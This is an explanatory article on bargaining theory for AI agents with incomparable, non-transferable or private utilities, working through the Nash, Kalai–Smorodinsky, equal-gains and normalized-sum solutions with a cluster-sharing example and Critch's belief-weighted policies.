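# Bargaining among cooperative AI agents with private and non-transferable utilities

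## What is a bargaining problem, and when can utility be transferred?

A bargaining problem arises when two or more agents can all gain by cooperating, can cooperate in more than one way, and rank those ways differently. An employer and a union both lose from a strike but want different wages. Two countries both gain from a trade treaty but prefer different tariffs. AI agents acting for different owners can face the same problem when they need the same computing cluster. They do better by sharing it than by blocking each other, but each wants more of the available hours. Bargaining theory studies which joint plan such agents should choose and which one they will choose.

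The standard mathematical form of the problem comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash left out nearly all the details of a real negotiation, such as who speaks first, what the goods are, and who argues better. He kept only how good each possible agreement is for each side and how good it is for each side to have no agreement. He also assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's tastes. The last assumption will often be false for AI agents that deal with strangers.

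### What the utility numbers mean

"How good" needs a scale, and Nash took his from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their construction starts from an agent's preferences, including its preferences between lotteries. Suppose the agent can rank any two prospects, its rankings form a consistent order without sudden jumps, and swapping one prize in a lottery for an equally good prize makes no difference to it. Then there is a utility function u that gives every prospect a number. A preferred prospect gets a higher number, and the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

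u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B)

This averaging property lets an observer measure an agent's utility from its choices. For an agent that wants computing time, the observer can assign utility 0 to getting none of a cluster and 1 to getting all of it. The observer then offers the agent a choice between a quarter of the cluster for certain and a lottery that gives it the whole cluster with probability p and nothing otherwise, and adjusts p until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 1/2, a quarter of the cluster has utility 1/2.

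The observer could, however, have picked numbers other than 0 and 1. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, compares this to temperature: 5 degrees Celsius and 41 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature on scales with different zeros and units. For a single agent, the relative size of two changes in utility stays the same when the scale changes. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defines this comparison by the agent's behaviour. Moving from A to A′ is a bigger gain for the agent than moving from B to B′ if the agent prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to one between B′ and A.

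No experiment of this sort connects two agents' utilities, because no agent ever chooses between its own satisfaction and another's as the other feels it. Each agent's function has its own a and b. If one agent claims that its 5 is more than the other's 3, multiplying the other's function by ten turns the 3 into 30 without changing that agent's preferences. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, states the general test: a comparison between persons has meaning only if it holds under every rescaling that leaves the information in the utility functions unchanged. With von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities alone, comparisons of levels and comparisons of gains both fail. Even if the parties agree on a common zero, few comparisons have meaning. One can then say, in an example of Shubik's, that a bundle of goods is worth twice as much as another to A and four times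 as much to B, since the unit cancels out of each ratio, but one still can't say which of them gets more from the bundle.

Any stronger comparison of agents' utilities requires a further convention. One option is to set every agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman considered justified where utility means the satisfaction of preferences. List holds that evidence alone cannot determine the right scale, but that a convention or a moral judgement can do so without being arbitrary, much as linguistic convention settles how to translate a foreign word. Harsanyi was more optimistic. He thought that common psychological laws, together with each person's characteristics, explain why people's utility functions differ, so a comparison is an estimate that may well be wrong but is still meaningful. His argument relies on the bargainers sharing an underlying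 psychology, and it isn't obvious how much of it applies to two AI systems with different designs and training.

### The feasible set, the disagreement point and the Pareto frontier

If each agent has a utility function, every possible agreement can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one agent's utility along each axis. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Each object can end up with either man, so there are 512 possible allocations. In one of them, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on utility scales that Nash says he chose arbitrarily.

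Lotteries fill the gaps between the points, because a coin toss between two allocations gives each man the average of his two utilities. The *feasible set* is every combination of utilities that the agents can reach together, including by lottery. It is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Nash also assumes that the set is bounded and includes its boundary, so for any continuous measure, some point in the set scores highest.

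The *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities the agents get if they reach no agreement. For Bill and Jack, these are the utilities each gets from keeping his own things. Since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, Nash sets each agent's zero at his disagreement utility, so the disagreement point becomes (0, 0). The unit of each scale can still be chosen freely.

When agents disagree, they may each pursue their own ends rather than do nothing, as in an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023). Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on Alice's ends or on Bob's. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her. Bob's is √(2a) + √(2b), where a and b are the units that Alice and Bob spend on him, so each agent's spending on him has diminishing returns. If both spend only on themselves, Alice gets 10 and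 Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If Alice instead spends 2 units on Bob and he spends 3 on her, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets √4 + √4 = 4. Both are better off, because Bob gains 2 from Alice's spending and loses only about 1.16 by spending less on himself.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible combinations at which no agent can gain without another losing. Alice and Bob start short of it, so both can gain by moving to it. Their interests are opposed along the frontier, so they bargain over which of its points to choose. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that selects one point from a feasible set, given a disagreement point.

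### Two agents and one cluster

Most of the issues appear in a small example where two AI agents divide one computing cluster. Agent 1 gets the share x and has utility x. Agent 2 gets the rest and has utility √(1 − x). If they fail to agree, both get utility 0. Agent 1 might have a long queue of equally valuable jobs, so each further slice is worth as much to it as the last, while Agent 2 has a few urgent jobs and then progressively less important ones.

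| Agent 1's share (x) | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.866 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

These points lie on the Pareto frontier, a curve that runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and bulges away from the origin. It starts shallow and gets steeper. If Agent 2 begins with the whole cluster, giving up the first quarter lowers its utility by 0.134, while giving up the last quarter lowers it by 0.5. Because of the bulge, gambling over the cluster is wasteful. A coin toss for the whole cluster yields (0.5, 0.5), which is no better for Agent 1 than an equal split and worse for Agent 2. Lotteries between the divisions and no deal can reach every point under the curve, so the feasible set is the whole region between the curve and the two axes.

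Both scales run from 0 to 1 only for convenience. Writing Agent 2's utility as 10√(1 − x) would describe exactly the same agent, so the 0.707 in the middle row is no evidence that Agent 2 benefits more from an equal split than Agent 1, whose utility is 0.5. The square root does matter, because it means that Agent 2 is indifferent between getting a quarter of the cluster for certain and an even chance of getting all of it, whereas Agent 1 would take the gamble. No change of scale can remove that difference. The main bargaining solutions disagree about which point on the curve the two agents should reach.

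### What transferable utility assumes

In the cluster example, the agents can shift utility only by shifting computing time, and the rate of exchange depends on the current split. Giving up a tenth of the cluster always lowers Agent 1's utility by 0.1. Receiving that tenth raises Agent 2's utility by 0.316 if it had nothing before, but by only 0.051 if it already had nine tenths. Because the rate is not constant, utility is non-transferable here, which is the general case.

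*Transferable utility* is the assumption that one agent can pass utility to another without loss. The exact form, as Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, set it out, is that every agent's utility splits into two parts:

U(plan, money) = u(plan) + money

Here "money" is the amount the agent receives, which is negative if the agent pays. Transferring one credit lowers the payer's utility by one and raises the recipient's by one, whatever the joint plan is and however much either agent has already paid. The agents can therefore pick the plan with the largest total utility, S, and divide S as they like. The frontier becomes the straight line on which the two utilities add up to S.

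The formula requires that an agent's ranking of plans, and the price it would pay to switch between them, do not depend on its wealth. When lotteries are involved, the agent must also be indifferent to risk in money, so that a certain 50 credits are as good as a coin toss for 100. The formula also assumes that no agent runs out of money. Kaneko and Wooders defend these conditions as an approximation for payments that are small relative to the agents' wealth.

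They also distinguish between whether the utility functions have the required shape and whether the agents are allowed to pay one another. In their example, three voters choose between two options by majority. The first option gives them utilities of 10, 10 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 0 and 15. All three value money in the required way. If they may pay one another, they can reach (5, 5, 10) by choosing the first option and having the first two voters each pay 5 to the third. If the rules forbid buying votes, only (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15) remain.

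Aumann (1960) proved in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities* that, for three or more agents, unrestricted transferability is equivalent to utilities being linear in money. The equivalence does not hold for two agents, because they divide a fixed total and one agent's utility curve can happen to mirror the other's exactly. A third agent changes the total left to any pair, and the curves then keep mirroring each other only if they are straight lines.

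The ability to pay cash does not by itself make utility transferable. Suppose that two agents each value money by its natural logarithm, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed for people, and that one holds 1,000 credits and the other 100. If the richer agent pays the poorer one 100 credits, its utility falls by 0.105 and the poorer agent's rises by 0.693, so the gain is 6.6 times the loss. With a second payment of 100, the loss is 0.118 and the gain is 0.405, which is only 3.4 times as large. Rescaling the agents' utilities could make a constant ratio one to one, but it cannot do so here because the ratio changes with each payment.

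How often the assumption holds well enough is an empirical question. Shubik thought linearity was more plausible for trustees and others who handle someone else's money than for people spending their own. Similarly, it seems more plausible for an AI agent that buys computing time for a company, much as a trustee would, than for an agent with a small fixed budget and one task, because that agent's last few credits may decide whether the task gets done.

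### Incomparable, non-transferable, unknown

In a bargaining problem, the agents' utilities may have no common scale, the agents may be unable to transfer utility to each other, or they may not know each other's utilities. Any of these difficulties can occur without the other two, though discussions of bargaining often treat them as one.

Even when traders can transfer utility and know each other's utility functions perfectly, their utilities may not be comparable. Shubik gives an example of two traders with utilities x² + 2y and x⁴ + 3y, where x and y are amounts of two goods. The second good works as money because each trader's utility is linear in it. If the traders divide two units of each good to maximize the sum of their utilities, everything goes to the second trader. If the first trader's function is multiplied by 100, everything goes to the first. The traders can use the second good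 to compensate each other, but that doesn't give them a common measure of benefit, and choosing one unit of money as everyone's unit of utility is just another convention.

Utility can be hard to transfer even when it is easy to compare. In another of Shubik's cases, two people inherit a painting, and both accept that it is worth 100 to the first and 80 to the second on a common scale. They may not sell it, cutting it up would ruin it, and neither can afford to buy the other out. Their best remaining option is a lottery. An even chance gives them expected utilities of 50 and 40, while a 4/9 chance for the first heir gives both about 44. If they had enough money and both valued it linearly, the first would take the painting and compensate the second.

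Private information can be the only obstacle to bargaining, even when utility can be transferred. Suppose two AI agents in one company trade services in internal credits. Both value credits linearly, and the company has ruled that a credit counts the same in either agent's account, so they have a common scale and a means of payment. Agent 1 can run a job for Agent 2 at a cost to itself of 5 credits. The job is worth either 4 or 9 credits to Agent 2, and only Agent 2 knows which. Agent 1 therefore cannot tell whether the job is worth more than it costs, and if the true value is 9, Agent 2 has a reason to understate it.

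Better information would solve that problem but not the other two. Nash's bargainers know each other's preferences completely, but their utility scales are still incomparable. The same is true of the two agents with the cluster, who also have no money. Treutlein built his model for agents in causally disconnected parts of a very large universe who might benefit from taking one another's values into account. These agents face all three problems, because they cannot pay each other, have no common utility scale, and can only guess what the others want.

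## How can agents choose a joint plan when their utility scales cannot be compared?

The simplest rule is to choose the plan with the largest total utility. As with Shubik's two traders, though, the result depends on the units of the utility functions. In the cluster example, the total, x + √(1 − x), is largest when Agent 1's share x is 0.75. Rescaling Agent 2's utility to 10√(1 − x) moves the maximum to x = 0, where Agent 1 gets nothing.

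If agents choose a plan where none of them could gain without another losing, they still maximize some weighted sum of their utilities, even if they don't intend to. They therefore need a way to choose the weights that does not depend on arbitrary units.

### Every efficient plan maximizes a weighted sum

Harsanyi proved a theorem about a single compromise utility function, u*, that could guide a group's decisions. He assumed that u* obeys the same von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions as an individual's utility function. Treutlein puts the other condition this way: if one plan is at least as good as another for every agent, then u* must be at least as high for that plan. It follows that u* is equivalent to a weighted sum of the agents' own functions, with no negative weights:

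u* = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If every agent is indifferent between two plans, then each plan is at least as good as the other for everyone, so u* must be the same for both. Therefore u* depends only on the agents' utilities. Since u* and the agents' utility functions all have the averaging property for lotteries, u* must change at a constant rate as any one agent's utility changes, which makes it a weighted sum of those utilities. The weights cannot be negative, because u* would then fall when one agent gained and nobody lost.

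Any point on the Pareto frontier can come out on top, given suitable weights. On the graph of the cluster example, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Maximizing the sum means sliding this line outward until it only just touches the feasible set. Because the set is convex, every frontier point has a line that touches the set there without cutting into it. For the cluster, the result is

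x = 1 − (w₂ / 2w₁)²

as long as w₂ is at most twice w₁. Equal weights give x = 0.75. If w₂ is 1.5 times w₁, Agent 1's share drops to 0.44, and if w₂ is twice w₁, Agent 1 gets nothing. Harsanyi's theorem therefore rules out wasteful plans but doesn't help the agents choose among the efficient ones. They have to bargain over the weights instead.

The theorem does not show that agents who each control part of the plan must all use the same weights, but Treutlein proves that they must when each agent's utility is the sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions. Suppose that A can give up 1 unit of its own utility to give B 3, and that B can give up 2 units to give A 2. If both do so, each ends up 1 ahead on its own scale, so they can tell that both benefit without comparing scales. Both can gain because A's actions exchange A's utility for B's at a rate of 1 to 3, while B's actions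 exchange them at 1 to 1. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum keeps adjusting its actions until its exchange rate matches its weights. Agents with different weights therefore stop at different rates and miss trades like this one.

The same point applies to Treutlein's Alice and Bob, since each agent's spending on Bob has its own diminishing returns. If Alice spends 4 units on Bob and he spends nothing on himself, his utility is √8, or about 2.83. If they each spend 2 on him, his utility is 4, and the total spent on Alice is unchanged. Their plan is efficient only if they spend equal amounts on Bob, as they do when they put the same relative weight on his utility. Treutlein's proof assumes smooth frontiers. At a corner, slightly different weights can lead to the same efficient plan.

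### Normalizing the scales

One way to choose weights is to put every utility function on a standard scale and then add them up. Range normalization, which Hausman defended, sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Variance normalization rescales the functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes, which requires some assumption about how likely each outcome is. Treutlein cites an argument for it by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord that if one knows very little about what the agents will want, equalizing variances gives them all the same chance of changing the group's choice.

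Both methods solve the problem of arbitrary units. If Agent 2's function is 10√(1 − x), its range is 10, and dividing by 10 restores √(1 − x). The range-normalized sum gives x = 0.75 with either function.

Treutlein objects that these methods can leave an agent worse off than with no deal. In his example, two players each have two actions. If each does what is best for itself, both get 0. If only player 1 switches, player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. If only player 2 switches, player 1 gets −3 and player 2 gets −1. If both switch, they get −4 and 2, respectively. When all four outcomes are equally likely, the two utility functions have the same variance, so normalizing them does not change their relative scale. The normalized sum is largest when only player 1 switches. A rational player 1 would refuse this plan because it would lose 1 and receive nothing in return, since player 2 is already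 doing what is best for player 1. Range normalization fails in the same way because both functions have a range of 4.

The range-normalized sum rule can leave an agent worse off than having no deal, even when another deal would benefit both agents. Suppose the agents in the cluster example have their own fallback hardware, so that the disagreement point is (0.1, 0.6) instead of (0, 0). The range-normalized sum still gives x = 0.75, because the best and worst feasible outcomes are unchanged. Agent 2 gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it would get without a deal.

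*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) defends a version of the range-normalized sum that avoids this failure. This version considers only outcomes that leave no agent below its disagreement utility. It rescales each agent's utility so that disagreement is 0 and the agent's best outcome in this smaller set is 1. With disagreement at (0.1, 0.6), the sum is largest at x = 0.40, where the agents get 0.40 and 0.77, so both gain. The rule still guarantees only that no agent loses. If the two agents must allocate one indivisible item, giving it to either one yields a normalized sum of 1, and the other gains nothing.

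### The Nash solution

Nash took a different approach. His solution is the feasible point that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over disagreement:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement utilities, and a point counts only if it gives each agent at least its disagreement utility. In the original cluster example, with disagreement at (0, 0), the product is x√(1 − x). It is largest at x = 2/3, where Agent 1's utility is 0.667 and Agent 2's is 0.577. If Agent 2's function is 10√(1 − x), every product becomes ten times as large, but the largest one is still at x = 2/3. Adding a constant to an agent's utility doesn't change the chosen point either, because the constant is also added to its disagreement utility and cancels out.

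Maximizing the product of the agents' gains means balancing percentage changes. If Agent 1 got another 2% of the cluster at x = 2/3, its gain would rise by 3.0% and Agent 2's would fall by 3.05%. If Agent 1 instead gave up 2% of the cluster to Agent 2, Agent 1's gain would fall by 3.0% and Agent 2's would rise by 2.96%. Percentages have no units, so the agents can compare these changes without a common utility scale.

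Bill and Jack's barter shows how maximizing the product of gains differs from maximizing their sum. In Nash's solution, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. As part of this trade, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56.

Nash derived the rule from conditions, or axioms, that he thought a solution should meet. Counting scale invariance, which he built into his set-up, there are four:

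1. **Efficiency:** no other feasible point is better for both agents.
2. **Scale invariance:** changing the unit or zero of an agent's utility function does not change the plan.
3. **Symmetry:** if the feasible set looks the same when the agents swap places, both get the same utility.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if some options disappear but the chosen point and the disagreement point remain, the agents still choose that point.

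Only the Nash solution satisfies all four. The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). In the cluster example, this means multiplying Agent 1's utility by 3/2 and Agent 2's by √3. After rescaling, no feasible point has utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, the line segment from that point to (1, 1) would lie inside the convex feasible set, and points on the segment close to (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. This is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product.

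The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the agents and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the square were the feasible set, the agents would have to choose (1, 1), because symmetry requires equal utilities and (1, 1) is the only efficient point with equal utilities. The actual feasible set is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom the agents must choose (1, 1) there too.

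Each axiom has a drawback. For example, efficiency can conflict with symmetry when the agents can't use lotteries. Peitler gives a case where the only possible outcomes are (1, 0.9), (0.9, 1) and (0, 0). Symmetry would require the agents to choose (0, 0), the only outcome that treats them equally, even though it is the worst for both.

Because the Nash solution is scale invariant, it cannot use comparisons of utility, even when the agents have good ones. For example, it would give each of Shubik's two heirs an equal chance of winning the painting, even if they would rather use their common scale to equalize their benefits.

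Symmetry ignores how much each agent contributes. Treutlein points out that two agents may have to receive equal treatment even when one of them produces most of the gains. Without this axiom, the other three allow any weighted product

(u₁ − d₁)^α × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α)

where α is between 0 and 1 and represents Agent 1's bargaining power. For the cluster, α = 2/3 gives Agent 1 a share of 0.8, and α = 1/3 gives it 0.5. The axioms don't determine α, so agents who drop symmetry have to settle it in some other way.

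Models of how negotiations proceed also support the Nash solution. In the best known, Ariel Rubinstein's, the agents take turns making offers. If each rejected offer carries a 10% chance that talks on the cluster break down for good, each agent offers the other just enough that waiting for the next round is no better than accepting. Agent 1 proposes a share of 0.701 for itself, and Agent 2, on its turn, proposes 0.631 for Agent 1. With a 1% chance of breakdown, the proposals are 0.670 and 0.663. As the chance approaches zero, both approach the Nash share of 2/3. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved in 1986 that this convergence holds generally. The result depends on both agents facing the same risk of breakdown. If they discount the future instead, the more impatient one gets less.

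### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and equal gains

Under the Nash solution, an agent can end up with less because the options have improved, which many people find unfair. In an example from *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), enlarging the feasible set moves the solution from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), so the second player gets less.

In a similar case, two agents get nothing if they disagree and can choose among three plans, worth (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), or lotteries over them. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). They then discover a fourth plan, worth (1, 0.7). For any given utility for Agent 1, the most Agent 2 can get is now at least as high as before, and usually higher. Yet the Nash solution moves to the new plan, which lowers Agent 2's utility from 0.75 to 0.7. The product of their utilities is higher under this plan because Agent 1's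 utility rises by a third while Agent 2's falls by only a fifteenth.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two agents. They kept Nash's axioms of efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry, but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if, for every utility level Agent 1 might demand, the most Agent 2 can get rises or stays the same, then Agent 2 must not end up with less. The same applies with the agents' roles reversed.

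To find their solution, let m₁ and m₂ be the most that each agent could get if the other got no less than its disagreement utility. The solution is the point on the Pareto frontier at which both agents get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

In the cluster example, either agent could have the whole cluster, so m₁ = m₂ = 1 and the condition is x = √(1 − x). This gives x = 0.618, and each agent gets 61.8% of its best possible gain. If Agent 2's function is 10√(1 − x), its best possible gain becomes 10, the factor of ten cancels, and x stays at 0.618. In the example with the fourth plan, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.77, 0.77), so both agents benefit from the new plan. They reach this solution by a lottery that selects the new plan with probability 0.77 and Agent 2's favourite plan otherwise.

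Monotonicity also has a drawback, because an agent's share now depends on outcomes that nobody expects to happen. An agent is protected from losing utility when its own prospects improve, but not when only the other agent's do. Suppose two agents can divide a total of 2 units of utility, and neither can receive more than 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give (1, 1). If Agent 2's limit then rises to 2, the Nash solution stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes (0.67, 1.33). Agent 1 loses a third of its utility because Agent 2 could in principle receive all 2 units.

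A third rule, equal gains, selects the frontier point at which u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂. In the original cluster example, it gives the same answer as Kalai–Smorodinsky, x = 0.618, but only because both scales run from 0 to 1. If Agent 2's utility function is instead 10√(1 − x), the condition becomes x = 10√(1 − x), and Agent 1's share rises to 0.990.

| Rule | Agent 1's share if u₂ = √(1 − x) | Agent 1's share if u₂ = 10√(1 − x) |
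|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.75 | 0 |
| Range-normalized sum | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Equal gains | 0.618 | 0.990 |

If Agent 2's preferences stay the same but are expressed in larger numbers, it wrongly gets more under the plain sum and less under equal gains. The textbook axioms listed in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* distinguish independence of the utility origin from independence of utility units. Equal gains satisfies the first because it compares gains rather than levels, but it fails the second, so "equal gains" has no definite meaning without a common unit. If there were a meaningful common unit, this failure would not be an objection. Equal gains would then have an advantage over Kalai–Smorodinsky, because if agents can always lower their own utility (free disposal), new options never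 reduce anyone's utility under equal gains.

### Should options that nobody chooses matter?

The choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky largely depends on whether one accepts independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* takes a standard objection to this axiom from Luce and Raiffa. In one game, player 2 could in principle get 100. A smaller game is the same except that it lacks every outcome that gives player 2 more than 50. The Nash solution is (5, 50) in both games, and player 2 can object that it ought to do better in the larger one. If the larger game's frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 100), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets this objection by giving player 2 a payoff of 50 in the larger game and 33.3 in the smaller one.

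The intuition behind the objection is that an option can be useful in bargaining even if nobody takes it. An agent with a very favourable option can offer to drop it if the other side drops one of its own. William Thomson made a related criticism in 1994, quoted in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025). If the options that disappear mostly favoured a particular agent, he asked, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" The paper responds by modifying the axiom, which leads to a wider class of solutions instead of a single rule.

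Nash defended the independence of irrelevant alternatives in 1950. Suppose two rational agents would agree that a certain bargain is fair when they have a large set of options. They should then be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of the options they have rejected, since they lose nothing by doing so. The promise leaves them with the same options as two agents who only ever had the smaller set, so both pairs should reach the same bargain. This argument is persuasive for agents who have already settled on a fair bargain, but less so for agents who start with the smaller set, because the missing options might have influenced what they considered fair, as the critics claim.

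A more practical defence is that the axiom makes bargaining less sensitive to which options someone chooses to list. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an agent can improve its share by adding a feasible but one-sided plan, much as Agent 2 benefited from its higher limit in the example above. Under the Nash solution, adding a plan changes the outcome only if the agents choose an option that the plan made available. This seems important for AI agents, which may be able to generate thousands of candidate plans easily.

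Someone who rejects independence of irrelevant alternatives can still accept the Nash solution, because other axioms also lead to it. Treutlein favours Terje Lensberg's axiom of multilateral stability, which applies to groups of varying size. Suppose three agents reach an agreement, and one of them takes its agreed utility and leaves. If the other two bargain again over what remains, they should reach the same agreement as before. The Nash solution has this property because, with the third agent's utility fixed, the plan that maximizes the product of all three gains also maximizes the product of the other two. Lensberg proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that combines this property with efficiency, scale invariance and equal treatment of the agents.

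Treutlein also gives a three-agent example in which he thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution goes wrong. Agents 1 and 2 have identical utility functions. Without a compromise the three agents have utilities of 2, 2 and 1, and cooperation creates a surplus of 1 to divide between the goal Agents 1 and 2 share and Agent 3's goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution splits the surplus in half, for utilities of (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, for about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). Treutlein considers this better because each agent in effect receives a third. But where agents are easy to copy, as software is, this looks more like a loophole. By the same formula, an owner who sent nine identical agents to bargain with a single opponent would get nine tenths of the surplus, so the Nash solution would need a rule about who counts as a separate party.

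The choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions may matter less than the dispute suggests. In the original cluster example, their allocations differ by about 5% of the cluster. With the disagreement point at (0.1, 0.6), Agent 1's share is 0.387 under Nash and 0.385 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Agreeing on the disagreement point matters much more, since moving it from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.6) reduces Agent 1's share by more than a fifth of the cluster under either solution.

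Peitler objects to both solutions because they prescribe a coin toss when two agents want the same indivisible item. An arbitrator with von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences could never strictly prefer the toss, because the toss's utility is the average of the utilities of giving the item to each agent outright, so it can't exceed both. Peitler argues that neither solution is rational in this sense. The repaired range-normalized sum is rational, since it ranks both allocations and the toss equally.

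One could object that a coin toss is fairer because it gives both agents a chance. Peitler answers that its appeal comes from considerations the model leaves out. People may value a public toss in its own right, in which case their utility functions should treat it as a different outcome from a secret one. A toss can also break a tie after the arbitrator has judged both allocations equally good, or stop a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. This answer works best for a single arbitrator who decides for everyone. Two agents bargaining for themselves have no obvious reason to choose jointly as one rational individual would, and an agent who would otherwise receive nothing has good reason to insist on the toss.

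Peitler also proposes a procedure for reaching the repaired sum's choice. All agents simultaneously propose a plan and rate how good it is for each of them from 0 to 1. If the proposals match, they carry out the plan. If not, the proposal with the highest total rating goes to a vote. Each agent in turn can accept it, or reject it and take a utility equal to its own rating in the proposal. If an agent rejects it, the others get only their disagreement utilities. Overstating how much others will like a plan is therefore risky, because they may prefer to reject it and take the stated utility. Peitler shows that every optimal plan that benefits all the agents is an equilibrium outcome of this procedure, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone.

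### Carrying out the plan

Once the agents have chosen a point on the frontier, they can find the weights for which that point maximizes the weighted sum of their gains. For the Nash solution, each agent's weight is 1 divided by its gain. In the cluster example the gains are 0.667 and 0.577, so the weights are 1.5 and 1.73, and the weighted sum 1.5x + 1.73√(1 − x) is largest at x = 2/3. Each agent's weighted gain is exactly 1, as if they had split a sum of money equally. Doubling an agent's utility function halves its weight, so the plan stays the same.

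The weights let agents act separately without further negotiation. Under the Nash solution, Treutlein's Alice and Bob get utilities of about 11.31 and 3.84, compared with 10 and 3.16 without a deal. The corresponding weights count a unit of Bob's utility 1.92 times as much as a unit of Alice's. If both maximize this weighted sum, Alice spends 1.85 of her 10 units on Bob, and Bob spends 1.85 of his 5 units on himself and the rest on her. Neither needs to observe the other's action, which is useful for agents who cannot communicate.

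This stops working if the frontier has straight stretches, because many combinations of actions then give the same weighted sum. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of two players can choose any pair of contributions that add up to 1, including pairs that hurt one of them, and the Nash solution is (1, 1). Player 1 might choose (2, −1), expecting player 2 to offset it with (−1, 2). If player 2 chooses (0.5, 0.5) instead, the result is (2.5, −0.5), which is efficient but leaves player 2 worse off than disagreement. The players could avoid this if both looked for a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out enough for agents to choose it without communicating, which here would be the even contribution (0.5, 0.5). Treutlein doubts that the problem will arise often, since both players' frontiers would have to be straight and have exactly the same slope.

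### When the agents have different beliefs

So far the weights have been fixed. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights can be wasteful when the agents disagree about facts. He considered two parties that jointly own a machine, such as two states that deploy an AI system together or a couple that buys a domestic robot. The machine makes a series of observations and takes an action after each one. The owners have different utility functions and make different predictions about what the machine will observe. An efficient policy, judged by the owners' expectations when they agree on it, must at every step maximize

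w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂]

where w₁ and w₂ are the initial weights, P₁ is the probability that owner 1's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions, and E₁[U₁] is owner 1's expected utility according to its own beliefs. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for owner 2. The machine thus evaluates each owner's interests using that owner's beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the owner whose beliefs predict its observations better.

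In Critch's example, a robot has to divide a cake between its two owners. Each owner gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The first owner is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the second is 90% sure that it will look green. If they agree to split the cake evenly whatever its color, each gets 20. If they agree that the first owner gets all of it on red and the second gets all of it on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

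No fixed weights can produce this result, because the robot would always split the cake if the weights were roughly equal and always favour the same owner if they were very unequal. Under Critch's formula, the weights start equal, and a red reading multiplies the first owner's by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1. The first owner then has nine times the second's weight and gets the cake. When the owners have the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂, so the relative weights never change and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's.

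Small differences in predictive accuracy compound. Suppose the machine makes ten observations, and one owner had given each a probability of 60% while the other had given each 50%. If the owners began with equal weights, the first ends up with 86% of the total weight. An owner could lose most of its influence over a jointly owned system because its forecasts were slightly worse, even if its interests mattered just as much as before.

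Whether agents should want such a policy is debatable. Both cake owners expect to come out ahead, but they cannot both be right about the sensors. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would expect each owner to get 15 from the bet, compared with 20 from splitting the cake. The bet is efficient only when each owner's expected payoff is calculated from that owner's own beliefs, which conflict with the other's. It also requires commitment, because the loser would want to renegotiate.

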